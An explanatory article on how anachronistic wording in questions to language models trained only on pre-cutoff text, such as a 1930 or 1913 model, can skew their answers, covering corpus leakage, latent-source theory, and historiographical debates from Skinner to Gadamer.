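# Anachronistic framing in prompts to historical language models

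## Language models that stop at a past date, and why people ask for their judgments

Historical language models, also called vintage models or cutoff models, are text-generating programs whose training material ends at a chosen past date, such as the close of 1930. Researchers build them to find out what people of an era knew, expected or approved of, without the hindsight of a present-day system. But people today write the questions, which can introduce anachronistic framing. This means anything in a question that comes from later than the model's training text, such as a word, an assumption, a list of answer choices, or the format of a chat with an assistant. It can push the answer toward present-day opinion or toward pastiche, an imitation of the past that exaggerates its recognisable features.

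In 1930, many school boards dismissed women teachers who married, and the practice was disputed. A researcher could ask a 1930 model about it with the question "Is it gender discrimination to fire a teacher for getting married?" or in words that a newspaper reader of the time would have found ordinary, such as "Ought a woman teacher to give up her post upon her marriage?" But in text from before 1931, "gender" is nearly always a term of grammar, and "discrimination" lacks the associations it later gained from decades of employment law.

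The first wording might lead the model to discuss grammar, or to condemn the school board, because the word "discrimination" already implies condemnation. The two answers might also reach the same verdict in different prose. A historian would care most about a change of verdict, but evidence for this is the scarcest, because most published measurements concern how well these models handle language and how closely their style fits the period. The models' moral judgments may plausibly shift with the wording too, but so far this is mostly an assumption.

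### From training text to an answer

A language model is a function that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the function's parameters, which are numbers, until it predicts a large body of text (the corpus) as well as it can. The information in an answer comes from the corpus or from the prompt, the text a user supplies. The corpus should contain no text from after a set date, called the cutoff.

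A model with only this training is a base model, which continues text. Given the question about the woman teacher, it may answer, or it may write a second question, as if continuing a list of debate topics. Instruction tuning, a further round of training on example requests with suitable replies, makes the model answer. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, released their 1930 model, talkie, in both forms.

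The example replies used to tune a model for easier use normally come from living annotators or a modern language model. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) argues that these replies bring in present-day habits of language even when they contain no present-day facts. Developers have tried to avoid this, for instance by making the examples out of old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, but tuning is still an added step between the model and its era's text where present-day influence can enter.

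Researchers can read a model's "view", meaning the way its probabilities lean, by two methods. Likelihood scoring leaves the writing to the researcher. The researcher fixes some candidate answers, and the model supplies the probability of each one after the question. For an answer *a* made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, following a question *q*, that probability is a product:

P(a | q) = p(a₁ | q) × p(a₂ | q, a₁) × …

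Suppose the teacher question gives "Yes" a probability of 2% and "No" 6%. The model favors "No", which lets the teacher stay, by three to one, but 92% of the time it would have written something else. Long answers have low probabilities because they are long, so researchers often divide the log probability by length. Luo and colleagues, for example, use bits per byte, which is −ln P(a | q) divided by the product of ln 2 and the number of bytes in the answer. A high figure means that the model gives the text a low probability for its length.

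The method's weakness is that a text's probability depends on its wording as well as its content. David Duvenaud, one of talkie's developers, gave an example in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. If a future president acquires a nickname, and one model gives that nickname a higher probability than another does, the difference can outweigh everything else in the score. Similarly, a 1930 model may give a candidate answer in modern English a low score because of its idiom, even if the opinion was familiar at the time.

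In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and a person or another model judges it afterwards. The program draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so a single answer is weak evidence. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how models' stances change in the later stages of training, sampled five answers to each question, each at most 256 tokens long. With base models, it also added "Response:" after the question to get an answer at all, and even this small addition is part of the framing. The judge, whether a person or a model, is from the present and has to decide what stance a paragraph in the style of 1930 expresses.

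### The models

Most of the historical models date from 2025 and 2026. The figures below come from Levine and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Kocur's *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a family of Polish models released in October 2026.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English: books, newspapers, periodicals, journals, patents, case law |
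| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 onward, nearly all books |
| Ranke-4B | several cutoffs, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | pre-1900 text |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | up to 1.2 billion | London English from 1800 onward |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | up to 349 million | about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 onward, mostly periodicals |
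| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 340 million | British texts from 1837 onward |

Talkie is the largest of these. In April 2026 its developers announced that they were training a successor on the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer, but they do not seem to have done so by early December. Small models have become cheap to build. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby model with 340 million parameters and a 1900 cutoff that cost about $80, and Kocur puts the cost of the Polish models at about $104.

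Language models that stop at a past date are all weak by current standards, partly because old text is scarce and partly because scanning and machine transcription introduce errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of pre-1931 texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. A muddled answer to a moral question may therefore come from bad transcriptions rather than from the era or the wording of the prompt.

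A cutoff date fixes only the latest date of a model's training text. TypewriterLM stops in 1913, but its corpus goes back to 1700, and most of it dates from between 1800 and 1900. A single collection of Harvard Library books supplies 97.7% of the text, so the model's judgments mostly reflect nineteenth-century print that one university library kept. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes talkie as a "mid-Atlantic ghost of 19th century print culture", so its judgments may not match the opinions of 1930.

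### Why anyone would ask them for judgments

People ask these models for judgments partly for historical research. Modern opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so no polls show what share of people in 1900 approved of a given practice. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who made Ranke-4B, hope in *History LLMs* that such models will extend measurements of attitudes and beliefs further into the past. They think an ordinary modern model cannot do this, because no instruction can remove its knowledge of what happened later. They compare it to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed.

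In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) provide some experimental support for the argument as it applies to style. Giving a contemporary model examples of period prose did not make it write consistently in period style. After further training on period text, the model's output fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from authentic period prose. They tentatively conclude that simulating past perspectives reliably may require training on period prose from the start.

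Göttlich and colleagues write that models with a fixed cutoff reproduce a period's "normative judgments" more reliably. Their article reports no measurement of this and refers readers to a public repository for future validation. It also relays a warning from their workshop in Zurich that what survives in archives, what gets digitised and which languages dominate all shape the model. Breen adds that talking to such a model cannot replace reading the sources, though it may offer a new way to approach them.

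The other reason is to measure how values change in the future. Conversation with AI systems may soon cause some of the change in people's values. The values of AI overseers, models that developers use to grade or monitor other models, may also change as each new version is trained partly on the output of earlier ones. Measuring these changes requires a fixed point of comparison. A cutoff model's parameters do not change after release, so a researcher in 2040 could ask it and the people or overseers of that year the same questions, and measure how much their answers differ.

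It is hard to find anyone who has proposed exactly this. Owain Evans's talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, which gave the vintage models their name, does not propose it. Evans wants to use the models to test how well AI can forecast and invent, since researchers can check the predictions that a model stopping in 2019 makes about 2020. He also wants them for what he calls time travel, a conversation with someone from 1700. Duvenaud likewise described the project that became talkie as a way to test forecasting methods on history.

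Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, come nearest. They worry that AI systems will absorb present-day moral errors and then entrench those errors in their users. To study this, they made 18 historical models to stand in for the people of each century from the 13th to the 21st, with one small and one large model per century. They use likelihood scoring on 5,104 questions to represent each model's values as a list of 19 numbers, one for each aspect measured. They compare two such lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. One of their tests simulates influence in both directions. An AI system learns from the stand-in for one century, the stand-in then trains on what the AI system writes, and the researchers compare how values change in the simulation with how they changed in history.

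That is a historical yardstick for value change under AI influence, but it differs from a fixed reference in two respects. The yardstick changes from century to century, and the scoring rewards closeness to later centuries, on the premise that moral change over the period was progress. A fixed reference would be used only to measure change, so it needs no such premise. A 1930 model would be a poor guide to values. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their time, including antisemitic statements. The ProgressGym models also began as copies of Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, and were then trained further on old text, so they still contain modern information.

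For a baseline from just before chatbots, a model with a recent cutoff would suit better than one that stops at 1930. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) already uses human text from before 2022 as a baseline for later changes in writing style, though not in values. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes suitable models, with up to 4 billion parameters and a separate cutoff for each month from 2013 to 2024. Whatever the cutoff, English will keep changing after it. If the questions are reworded to match the English of 2040, the model's answers can change even though the model has not.

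### Two ways for the present to get in

Later knowledge can reach a cutoff model through its training, which is corpus leakage, or through the question, as prompt-supplied information.

Levine and colleagues asked talkie, a model with a 1930 cutoff, who was president of the United States in 1936 and what important laws he signed. It named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act, but dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933. Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, so the model might have guessed his name by chance. But the question didn't mention the laws, so their titles must have come from later text that leaked into the training corpus. The 13-billion-parameter model's answers also show traces of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

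Levine and colleagues name two ways that text from after 1930 gets into a corpus meant to end in 1930. Some modern documents have the wrong date in the catalogue, and some old documents contain later additions, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes. Periodicals are prone to the first error because a library may keep one record for a whole series and date it by the first issue, so a program that reads the record can date a 1950 volume to 1890. Scanning and transcription can also add modern text. Luo and colleagues report that TimeCapsuleLLM still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", and Levine and colleagues found that the newest transcription software, which is built on modern language models, sometimes inserts modern facts into its transcriptions of old pages.

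Kocur audited the Polish corpus and found that 13 of the 3,978 scans from outside the Polish digital libraries came from lending collections that hold modern editions still in copyright. The date field had flagged none of them. The literary part of the corpus also contained late translations filed under the period of the original, including 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish version from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that, after cleaning, later text from this literary source makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the corpus. The search also raised false alarms. An encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the scanner had misread 1289, and a 1908 newspaper mentioned 1968 as the year in which a loan would be paid off.

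Evans thinks zero leakage is impossible even in principle, because later generations chose which old texts to keep. But developers are getting closer to the engineering goal of very low leakage.

Filtering the corpus does not stop information from reaching the model through the question. The model computes P(a | q), the probability of an answer *a* given a question *q*, and filtering changes P but not *q*. If Levine and colleagues had asked whether Roosevelt was right to sign the National Recovery Act, they would have told the model that he signed it, and an answer that used those names would have been no evidence of what the corpus contained.

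The choice of subject alone can do the same. In the interview, Duvenaud called this "data poisoning just through the questions you ask". People ask about a war in hindsight because they know it happened. If a visitor from the future asked whether Duvenaud was worried about Lithuania invading Canada, the reply would be, "Well, I wasn't until you asked me." For forecasting, Duvenaud's partial remedy is to score whole newspaper headlines instead of asking about chosen events, so that each headline competes with every other possible headline.

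A moral question can't avoid this problem as easily, because it has to name what it asks about. Any name for the teacher's dismissal reflects someone's point of view, and "gender discrimination" includes a later period's judgment that the dismissal was wrong. Even if a 1930 model's training corpus contained no later text, the first line of the prompt would still introduce that judgment.

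## How a question's wording changes the answer of a model that has never read modern text

A present-day word in a question can change a model's answer even if the model's corpus contains no present-day writing. The usual explanation is that a language model continues the prompt as if it were the opening of some document, and only the wording indicates that document's type, author and date. This unstated combination is called the latent source.

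### Guessing the document from its first line

The theory comes down to one equation:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_z P(answer | z, prompt) × P(z | prompt)

The letter z stands for a possible source, such as a sermon, a law report or a reform tract, and the sum runs over all of them. P(z | prompt) is the weight on source z after the model has processed the prompt. P(answer | z, prompt) is the probability that a text from that source would continue with this answer. The model's answer is therefore an average over sources, weighted toward those that fit the wording.

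By itself, the equation is a rule of probability that holds for almost any list of sources. It becomes a claim about language models if we also assume that each source's weight follows Bayes' rule, so that P(z | prompt) is proportional to P(prompt | z) × P(z). A source then has a high weight if it is common in the training text and often contains wording like the prompt's.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Short biographies tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and the examples together make that kind of text the likely source. For artificial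 training text with a simple hidden structure, Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows, provided the right source is distinct enough from the others.

The proof assumes that the prompt's source is among those in the training text and that this source could have produced the prompt. A modern question to a cutoff model breaks the first assumption. Text from before 1931 contains no present-day questionnaires about gender discrimination, so the model has to give weight to old sources that resemble one, and the theorem doesn't establish which ones.

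Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applied the same idea to authors. He generated a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements. A third of the articles came from authors who believed one set of statements, a third from authors who believed another set, and a third from authors who believed both, contradictions included. A small network trained on the articles without author labels still represented the author's type internally. A simple classifier identified that type 98% of the time from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type of author, the network wrote that type's statements 89% of the time.

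He also points to an experiment with real models, on questions that people often answer wrongly. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so changing the implied author was enough to change how often the models answered truthfully.

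### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that reform tracts make up 10% of a 1913 model's corpus, and that the phrase "the economic independence of women" appears ten times as often in them as in the other texts. Suppose also that the question of whether a married teacher should keep her post is answered yes 90% of the time in the tracts and 20% of the time in everything else.

Without the phrase, the chance of yes is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 27%. With the phrase in the question, Bayes' rule gives the tracts a weight of

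(0.10 × 10) / (0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 1) = 1 / 1.9 ≈ 53%

and the chance of yes becomes 0.53 × 0.90 + 0.47 × 0.20 ≈ 57%. The majority answer has flipped from no to yes, and every text involved dates from before the cutoff.

A second phrase just as typical of reformers would strengthen the effect. If the two phrases occur independently within each kind of text, the odds of a tract rise from 10:9 to 100:9, and the chance of yes rises to about 84%. Reweighting alone can't raise that chance above 90%, because the result is an average of 90% and 20%. If the model answered yes 99% of the time, the wording must also have changed P(answer | z, prompt), meaning how a given source would continue, as happens when a question contains its own answer.

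Period wording doesn't guarantee a neutral question either. In the example, "the economic independence of women" is a period phrase that favors one answer, and a phrase from a church newspaper would favor the opposite one. The original 27% also doesn't measure the share of people in 1913 who agreed, because reformers may have published out of proportion to their numbers. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, cautions that a model of texts may not represent the minds of the people who wrote them.

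### How well the theory holds up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) provide the best recent support in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed modern models up to 128 examples of answers from a particular persona, such as a narcissist, then asked for a yes or no on whether the model would say a given statement. In their version of the theory, each example adds evidence for the persona, but later examples add less. They also shifted the models' internal activations toward the persona, which the theory treats as changing the persona's prior probability. The theory's predictions for settings not used to fit it correlated with the models' actual probabilities at r = 0.98.

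The answers changed along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then abruptly. If prompts to cutoff models behave the same way, several modern words might have no effect, and one more might change the answer. But Bigelow and colleagues mostly tested two-way contrasts, fitted averages rather than single answers, and used models of about 8 billion parameters. Ordinary questions also don't contain a series of matched examples. *Stories in Space* (2026) extends the theory to free-form text and treats reading a story as a path through a space of concepts whose probabilities change along the way.

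There is some evidence that wording can imply a date. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss a modern model that, after further training to use archaic bird names, stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true only in the late nineteenth century. On their account, the old names were evidence that the speaker lived then. However, the cue came from training rather than a prompt, and they are unsure how complete their account is.

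An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, looked for dates inside modern models. They found patterns of internal activity corresponding to eras of English and Chinese, and adding the Old English pattern made genuine Old English text easier for the model to predict. For the oldest era, removing the style-related part of the pattern let more later knowledge into the output, so the model's representation of when a text was written seems partly linked to the text's style. For Middle and Early Modern texts, removing style did not have this effect overall. This study comes closer to observing a latent date than anything else here, but its last era of English runs from 1700 to the present, so it can't distinguish 1913 from 2026. It also did not examine cutoff models.

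*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) provides the main evidence against the theory. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin. It can predict the next toss immediately, or first generate more tosses from its own predictions and then predict the one after those. For a Bayesian predictor, the two probabilities are the same on average, because the generated tosses contain no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some settings, where their predictions drifted as the generated sequences grew longer. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian.

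*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reaches the milder conclusion that models often update much as Bayes' rule requires, but start from badly calibrated priors and are affected by the order of the examples. The equation therefore predicts the direction of a phrase's effect on an answer better than its size. In free generation, the model's own first sentence also becomes part of the text it continues, so a long answer may drift for the reason Falck and colleagues identified.

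A deeper weakness is that the analyst chooses the sources. Andreas invented the writers behind his encyclopedia, so he knew who they were, but nobody has a list of the sources in TypewriterLM's corpus, and "reform tract" is a historian's label. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) counts any latent information that helps the model learn from the prompt as a "concept". An analyst with that much freedom can explain almost any result afterwards by naming another source. A fair test would be to count how often a phrase occurs in reform tracts and elsewhere in the corpus, predict which way it should move the answer, and only then ask the model. None of these papers does this for a cutoff model.

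### How present-day framing enters a question

A question may contain words the model has never seen. "Is sexism common among school boards?" uses a word from the 1960s. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) note in *TimeCapsule* that modern tokenizers split the old spelling "connexion" into "con", "nex" and "ion". They trained a tokenizer on nineteenth-century text to avoid this, but such a tokenizer might split "sexism" into "sex" and "ism", each of which has its own associations.

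Grigorian and Yaghoobian gave their 1875 model, TimeCapsuleLLM, three words for later inventions. It continued "computer" with "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied infiltrated with pus", "internet" with "the sea, and the sea is its great enemy", and "airplane" with garbled text about an air pump. They interpret the lung text as period reasoning that links computing to statistics, then to statistics of life and death, and then to disease. But they print only one continuation for each word and don't test this chain of associations. The word may just as well have been meaningless to the model, which then produced text like that in the 10,121 medical texts in its corpus. Many samples for each word would help to settle this, as would a comparison with made-up words such as "compuner", since the chain would not explain the lung text if those words produced it too.

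A model trained only on old text may misread a word whose meaning has since changed. A town resident today who asks "Should the council do more to control traffic?" is thinking of cars. Luo and colleagues prompted a tuned version of their 1913 model to define nine words whose meanings changed during industrialisation. It defined "traffic" as moving goods, persons or ideas, and as commerce, chiefly in matters of trade. So the model might respond to the resident's question with a sound period judgment about regulating trade, perhaps the drink trade, which temperance writers called "the liquor traffic".

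The model defined "matches" as "the act of matching or adjusting any thing in competition" and didn't mention the kind that light fires. It defined "coach" as a horse-drawn vehicle, not a railway carriage, but it defined "train", "wheel" and "gear" in terms of locomotives, although wheels are much older. Luo and colleagues count five earlier senses and four later ones among the nine answers, so a cutoff date doesn't determine which sense the model will give. They call the probes preliminary and add that the sense can depend on the prompt and its context. A sentence about striking matches on a box, for example, might well bring out the fire-lighting sense.

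**Facts and values that the question takes for granted.** "Why was it wrong to deny American women the vote until 1920?" gives a 1913 model both a date it could not know and a verdict. Whatever its source, a text that opens this way is likely to continue with reasons why it was wrong. In an example from Andreas, a text begins to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who believed this would write, though hardly any author in the training text does. Such a presupposition changes P(answer | z, prompt) directly, so the ceiling on reweighting doesn't apply.

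A multiple-choice question can offer only answers that the era did not have, as in "Is divorce (a) a personal choice, (b) a human right or (c) a mental health issue?" A clergyman in 1913 might have called it a sin, and a lawyer might have called it a remedy for adultery. With likelihood scoring, one of the three options always ranks first, however improbable all three are. Researchers can show that all three are improbable by reporting their combined probability along with their relative scores, although unfamiliar idiom can also lower the combined probability.

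A question such as "On a scale from 1 to 5, how acceptable is corporal punishment?" resembles a modern opinion poll, and a 1913 corpus has little like it. A request to a "helpful assistant" is also out of place, because an assistant in 1913 was usually a junior colleague or a shop worker. Marks and colleagues describe a modern chatbot as a model that continues a transcript between a user and an assistant. An old corpus has no such transcripts. Its nearest equivalents include catechisms, court testimony and parliamentary questions, each with its own conventions. A catechism, for example, gives the approved answer without expressing any doubt.

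Luo and colleagues drew some of their training dialogues from catechisms, literary conversations and parliamentary debates. Tone matters as well as format. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen found that a prompt's tone could call up different "chronological layers" of talkie.

All five are hard to distinguish from a small model misreading the question. In tests by Luo and colleagues on hard school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, TimeCapsuleLLM got 22.0% right, TypewriterLM 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. Andreas notes that models have particular trouble with negation, which is common in moral questions ("Is it wrong not to…?"). If a model answers differently in modern and period wording, the reason may be only that it misread one of them. One check is to ask, in the same modern phrasing, a question on which everyone in the period agreed. If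 the model gets that wrong, its answer to the disputed question is weak evidence of the era's judgment.

### Where a modern-looking answer comes from

Suppose a 1913 model replies that the school board "has discriminated against her on account of her sex, and she has the same right to her post as a man". A useful first step is to check whether the answer is actually modern. In a small study by Grigorian and Yaghoobian, one of two literary scholars decided that a Dickens passage was machine-written because it contained "brick-and-mortar", which he thought dated from the 1990s.

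An answer that looks out of place may echo the prompt, reflect a minority view from the period, come from modern text that leaked into the training corpus, or result from later tuning.

| Origin | If the question is put in neutral period wording | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Echo of the prompt | The modern content disappears | The answer adds nothing to what the question supplied |
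| Minority voice of the period | It still turns up in some samples | Securely dated texts from before the cutoff make the same argument |
| Corpus leakage | It can persist | The corpus contains later text with the same content |
| Later tuning | It can persist | The base model does not favour it, and neither does a version tuned on different examples |

In their test of historical knowledge, Luo and colleagues described an event to the model and gave no credit for repeating the description. When they asked an early version of TypewriterLM about a Civil Rights Act that "abolishes segregation in the USA", it dated the act to 1964. The question mentioned segregation but not the year, so the answer suggested that later text had leaked into the training data. They traced the leak to a likely source, a late volume of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

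Values are harder to trace because they aren't tied to a particular year. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into their model without their test detecting them, since someone would have to elicit particular answers and judge them. Suppose the model argues that a married woman has a right to her job. A reformer in 1910 or a judge in 1975 could have written that. Finding the argument in a text from 1910 shows that it could have come from that period, but not that the model drew on that text.

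A single answer also can't show whether it reflects a minority or a majority view. In the invented example, more than a quarter of answers would be yes even without the reform phrase. A researcher who sampled once and got a yes might suspect leakage, or conclude that 1913 was more progressive than historians had thought. Repeated sampling would show the split between yes and no answers, and changing the implied source should shift it, with more yes answers after a reformer's phrase and fewer after a churchman's.

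Comparing a tuned model with its base model doesn't conclusively show whether tuning introduced a modern answer, because tuning also brings out knowledge the base model already had. In the same test, base talkie correctly recalled 2.9% of events from before its cutoff, and tuned talkie recalled 34.5%. Under a looser standard, the share of later events that the model showed some knowledge of also rose, from 0.3% to 0.9%. A modern answer that appears only after tuning may therefore come from modern text that leaked into the base model's training data but that the base model could not turn into an answer. Likelihood scoring helps with this problem because it doesn't require the base model to write an answer.

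Comparing two versions of the same base model with different tuning also helps. Luo and colleagues released two for TypewriterLM, one tuned on 1,030 examples and the other on 287,860. They restricted the replies in nearly all of these examples to words from a pre-1913 passage and a short list of function words. But Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions for most of the smaller set, and language models helped choose which question-and-answer pairs to keep in both sets. That selection could introduce present-day preferences even if the replies contain only old words.

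## Whether the past can be questioned in present-day terms at all

Tracing a modern-looking answer to its origin assumes that the question had an answer in 1913. Some historians and philosophers deny this for many of the questions people today most want to ask. Their arguments are about how to read old books, but most also apply to a language model trained on such books.

### Answers to questions nobody was asking

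The historian Quentin Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, attacked the habit of reading old authors as if they had taken part in debates that began after their deaths. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who distinguished the executive role of a ruler from the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars argued over whether Marsilius had a doctrine of the separation of powers, the principle that political freedom depends on keeping those roles separate. But Marsilius took the distinction from Aristotle and wasn't discussing freedom, and the historical argument behind the doctrine first appeared some two centuries after his death. Skinner thinks the scholars who answered "no" were as confused as those who answered "yes", because both assumed Marsilius could have addressed the question.

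Likelihood scoring makes this mistake easy to repeat because it always ranks one answer first. If a 1913 model ranks "No" first when asked whether a school board was sexist, that would not show that people in 1913 excused sexism. As Skinner puts it, "Failing presupposes trying". People can't be said to have failed to condemn something as sexist if they didn't have that description and so could not have tried.

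Skinner also objects to treating everything an author wrote as one body of thought. Commentators call John Locke a liberal because of views he held in his fifties, but in his thirties his politics were authoritarian and he would have rejected those views. If one man's works don't express a single view, two centuries of print are even less likely to, so "what did 1913 think?" is already a doubtful question.

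Period wording doesn't fully answer Skinner either, because writers can use the same words for incompatible purposes. Lamb's *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism* discusses Skinner's example of Machiavelli's claim that mercenary armies always undermine liberty. The sentence is easy to understand, but a reader also needs to know whether Machiavelli was repeating a truism or saying something new. Similarly, "A woman's place is in the home" might be a commonplace in a household manual of 1850 and a reply to suffragists in 1912. The probability a model assigns to the sentence doesn't, on its own, distinguish these uses.

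In the 1930s, R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher and archaeologist who influenced Skinner, had made the more general argument that a statement has no definite meaning apart from the question it answers. Suppose a car won't start, and the driver tests a spark plug and reports that "number one plug is all right". That answers "Is this plug the reason the car won't go?" and not "Why won't the car go?" Collingwood concluded that two statements can contradict each other only if they answer the same question.

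The natural measure of anachronistic framing is the wording gap, the difference between a model's answers to a question in modern and in period wording. But part of this gap may come from having asked two different questions. Suppose a 1930 model answers yes to both "Is it gender discrimination to fire a teacher for getting married?" and "Ought a woman teacher to give up her post upon her marriage?" The answers look like opposite verdicts, but the first question is about how to classify an act, and the second is about what a woman should do. Someone in 1930 could consistently have thought that the rule discriminated between the sexes and that it was right to do so.

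Collingwood thought moral words were especially likely to mislead. He compared philosophers who translate a Greek word as "ought", with its modern sense of moral obligation, to a man convinced that the Greek for "trireme" means "steamer". When told that Greek descriptions of triremes don't fit steamers, the man concludes that the Greeks had a muddled theory of steamers. A researcher who marks a cutoff model's odd answer as an error could be making the same mistake, although models this weak may well simply be wrong.

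Göttlich and colleagues support historical models by citing Collingwood's emphasis on reimagining past thought, and they describe language models as a new way to put it into practice. That fits only part of what he wrote. In *The Idea of History*, Collingwood says historians re-enact past thought in their own minds, working from documents that they criticise instead of simply believing. They start with a surviving text and have to find out what question its author meant it to answer. Someone prompting a model starts with a question and gets an answer that nobody in the period gave. That answer may still suggest where to look in the documents.

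### The case for asking anyway

Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher best known for *Truth and Method* (1960), held that nobody can leave their own time to understand another. A reader has a horizon, meaning everything visible from where that reader stands, and needs the assumptions that come with it to make any sense of an old text. Gadamer described understanding as a "fusion of horizons", in which the reader's assumptions meet those of the text and may change. On this view, a present-day question is a normal place to begin, provided the reader is willing to revise it.

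Gadamer also criticized Collingwood's argument that we can identify a past thinker's problem only by working back from the solution, so any problem we can identify must have been solved. Collingwood thought nobody would ever know the plan of Villeneuve, the French admiral at Trafalgar, because Villeneuve lost. According to Fear (2017), in *Was He Right?*, Gadamer replied that the argument works only if we give the winners a special importance in world history. Fear agrees that it fails, since a failed solution can still be good evidence of the problem. This matters for an era's moral judgments, which include arguments that lost.

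John Dunn, whose work Skinner credited as an influence on his own essay, gave the present a more limited role. In *The Identity of the History of Ideas* (1968), he wrote that the history of philosophy has to be "Whig as to subject-matter" but "Tory as to truth". Whig history tells the past as a story leading up to the present. Dunn meant that historians inevitably choose what to study based on present concerns, but those concerns shouldn't determine what they find. For example, people ask a 1930 model about the dismissal of married teachers because they have grown up with employment law that forbids it.

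Lamb goes further and rejects Skinner's claim that there are no lasting questions in philosophy. Some authors meant their arguments to be abstract enough to apply beyond their own time, and Lamb sees nothing wrong with reporting, say, what David Hume thought about induction. He also borrows the philosopher Mark Bevir's distinction between a method, which an interpreter must follow to get the right answer, and a heuristic, which might help. A feminist method would require every interpretation to use the concept of patriarchy, while a feminist heuristic would only suggest trying it. A researcher can use "sexism" as a heuristic to decide which school-board disputes to look up, even if the word never appears in a prompt.

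The two sides may partly want different things. Frazer, in *The Ethics of Interpretation in Political Theory and Intellectual History*, argues that historical and "presentist" readers disagree about which activity is valuable, not about the best means to a shared end. Users of cutoff models are divided in a similar way. A historian studying 1913 can work from the period's own questions, but someone who wants a fixed reference for measuring how values change by 2040 needs questions that make sense at both dates. If Skinner were entirely right that there are only "individual answers to individual questions", neither that measurement nor any long-running opinion survey would be possible.

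Collingwood's version allows more comparison between periods. He denied that Plato's city-state and Hobbes's absolutist state were two examples of one unchanging thing, but he thought a traceable historical process connected them. A comparison between 1930 and 2040 could rest on such a connection, if someone traces it for each concept.

Skinner never claimed that historians could empty their minds. Fear reports that when the philosopher Charles Taylor asked whether a historian could avoid taking a stand on the truth of past ideas, Skinner replied that "no historian can ever perform such an act of forgetting". A cutoff model is attractive because it never learned the later ideas that a historian would have to forget, but the person writing the prompt still knows them. Gadamer and Dunn defend the influence of the present on the choice of subject and on how people interpret the answer, but neither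 gives a reason to put present-day words into the prompt if period words would do.

### Purity and conversation

Researchers who build and test historical models draw on the same philosophers. In their study of imitated period prose, Underwood and colleagues suggest that anachronism may be "in some sense unavoidable", for practical as well as philosophical reasons. No authentic conversations exist between a twenty-first-century questioner and a respondent from 1914, so developers who want a model to hold one have to make up the examples, and they may have to give up some authenticity to get fluent conversation. *Chronologic*, a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, makes the claim more firmly. Citing Gadamer, it argues that historical models that interact with people today "will have to lose some of their purity". It also suggests that the first plausible historical chatbots may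 come from models that know about later history and reflect on it, rather than from models kept ignorant of it.

That argument is persuasive for chatbots, but likelihood scoring doesn't require a conversation. *Chronologic* itself describes an experiment in which a researcher would take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how its probability changes with the stated date, nationality or genre. The researcher would still pick the book for present-day reasons, but the advice is authentic and the description around it could be in period words too. The experiment remains a proposal because none of the models tested so far scored well enough to provide a firm basis for it.

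Gadamer's term "fusion of horizons" makes tuning a historical model on invented dialogues sound slightly better than it is. In a fusion of horizons, readers discover what they had been assuming and can revise it. Developers who tune a model this way mix present and past before the user asks anything, and the user can't easily tell which assumptions came from which. The mixing may be necessary, but it doesn't by itself produce the understanding Gadamer had in mind.

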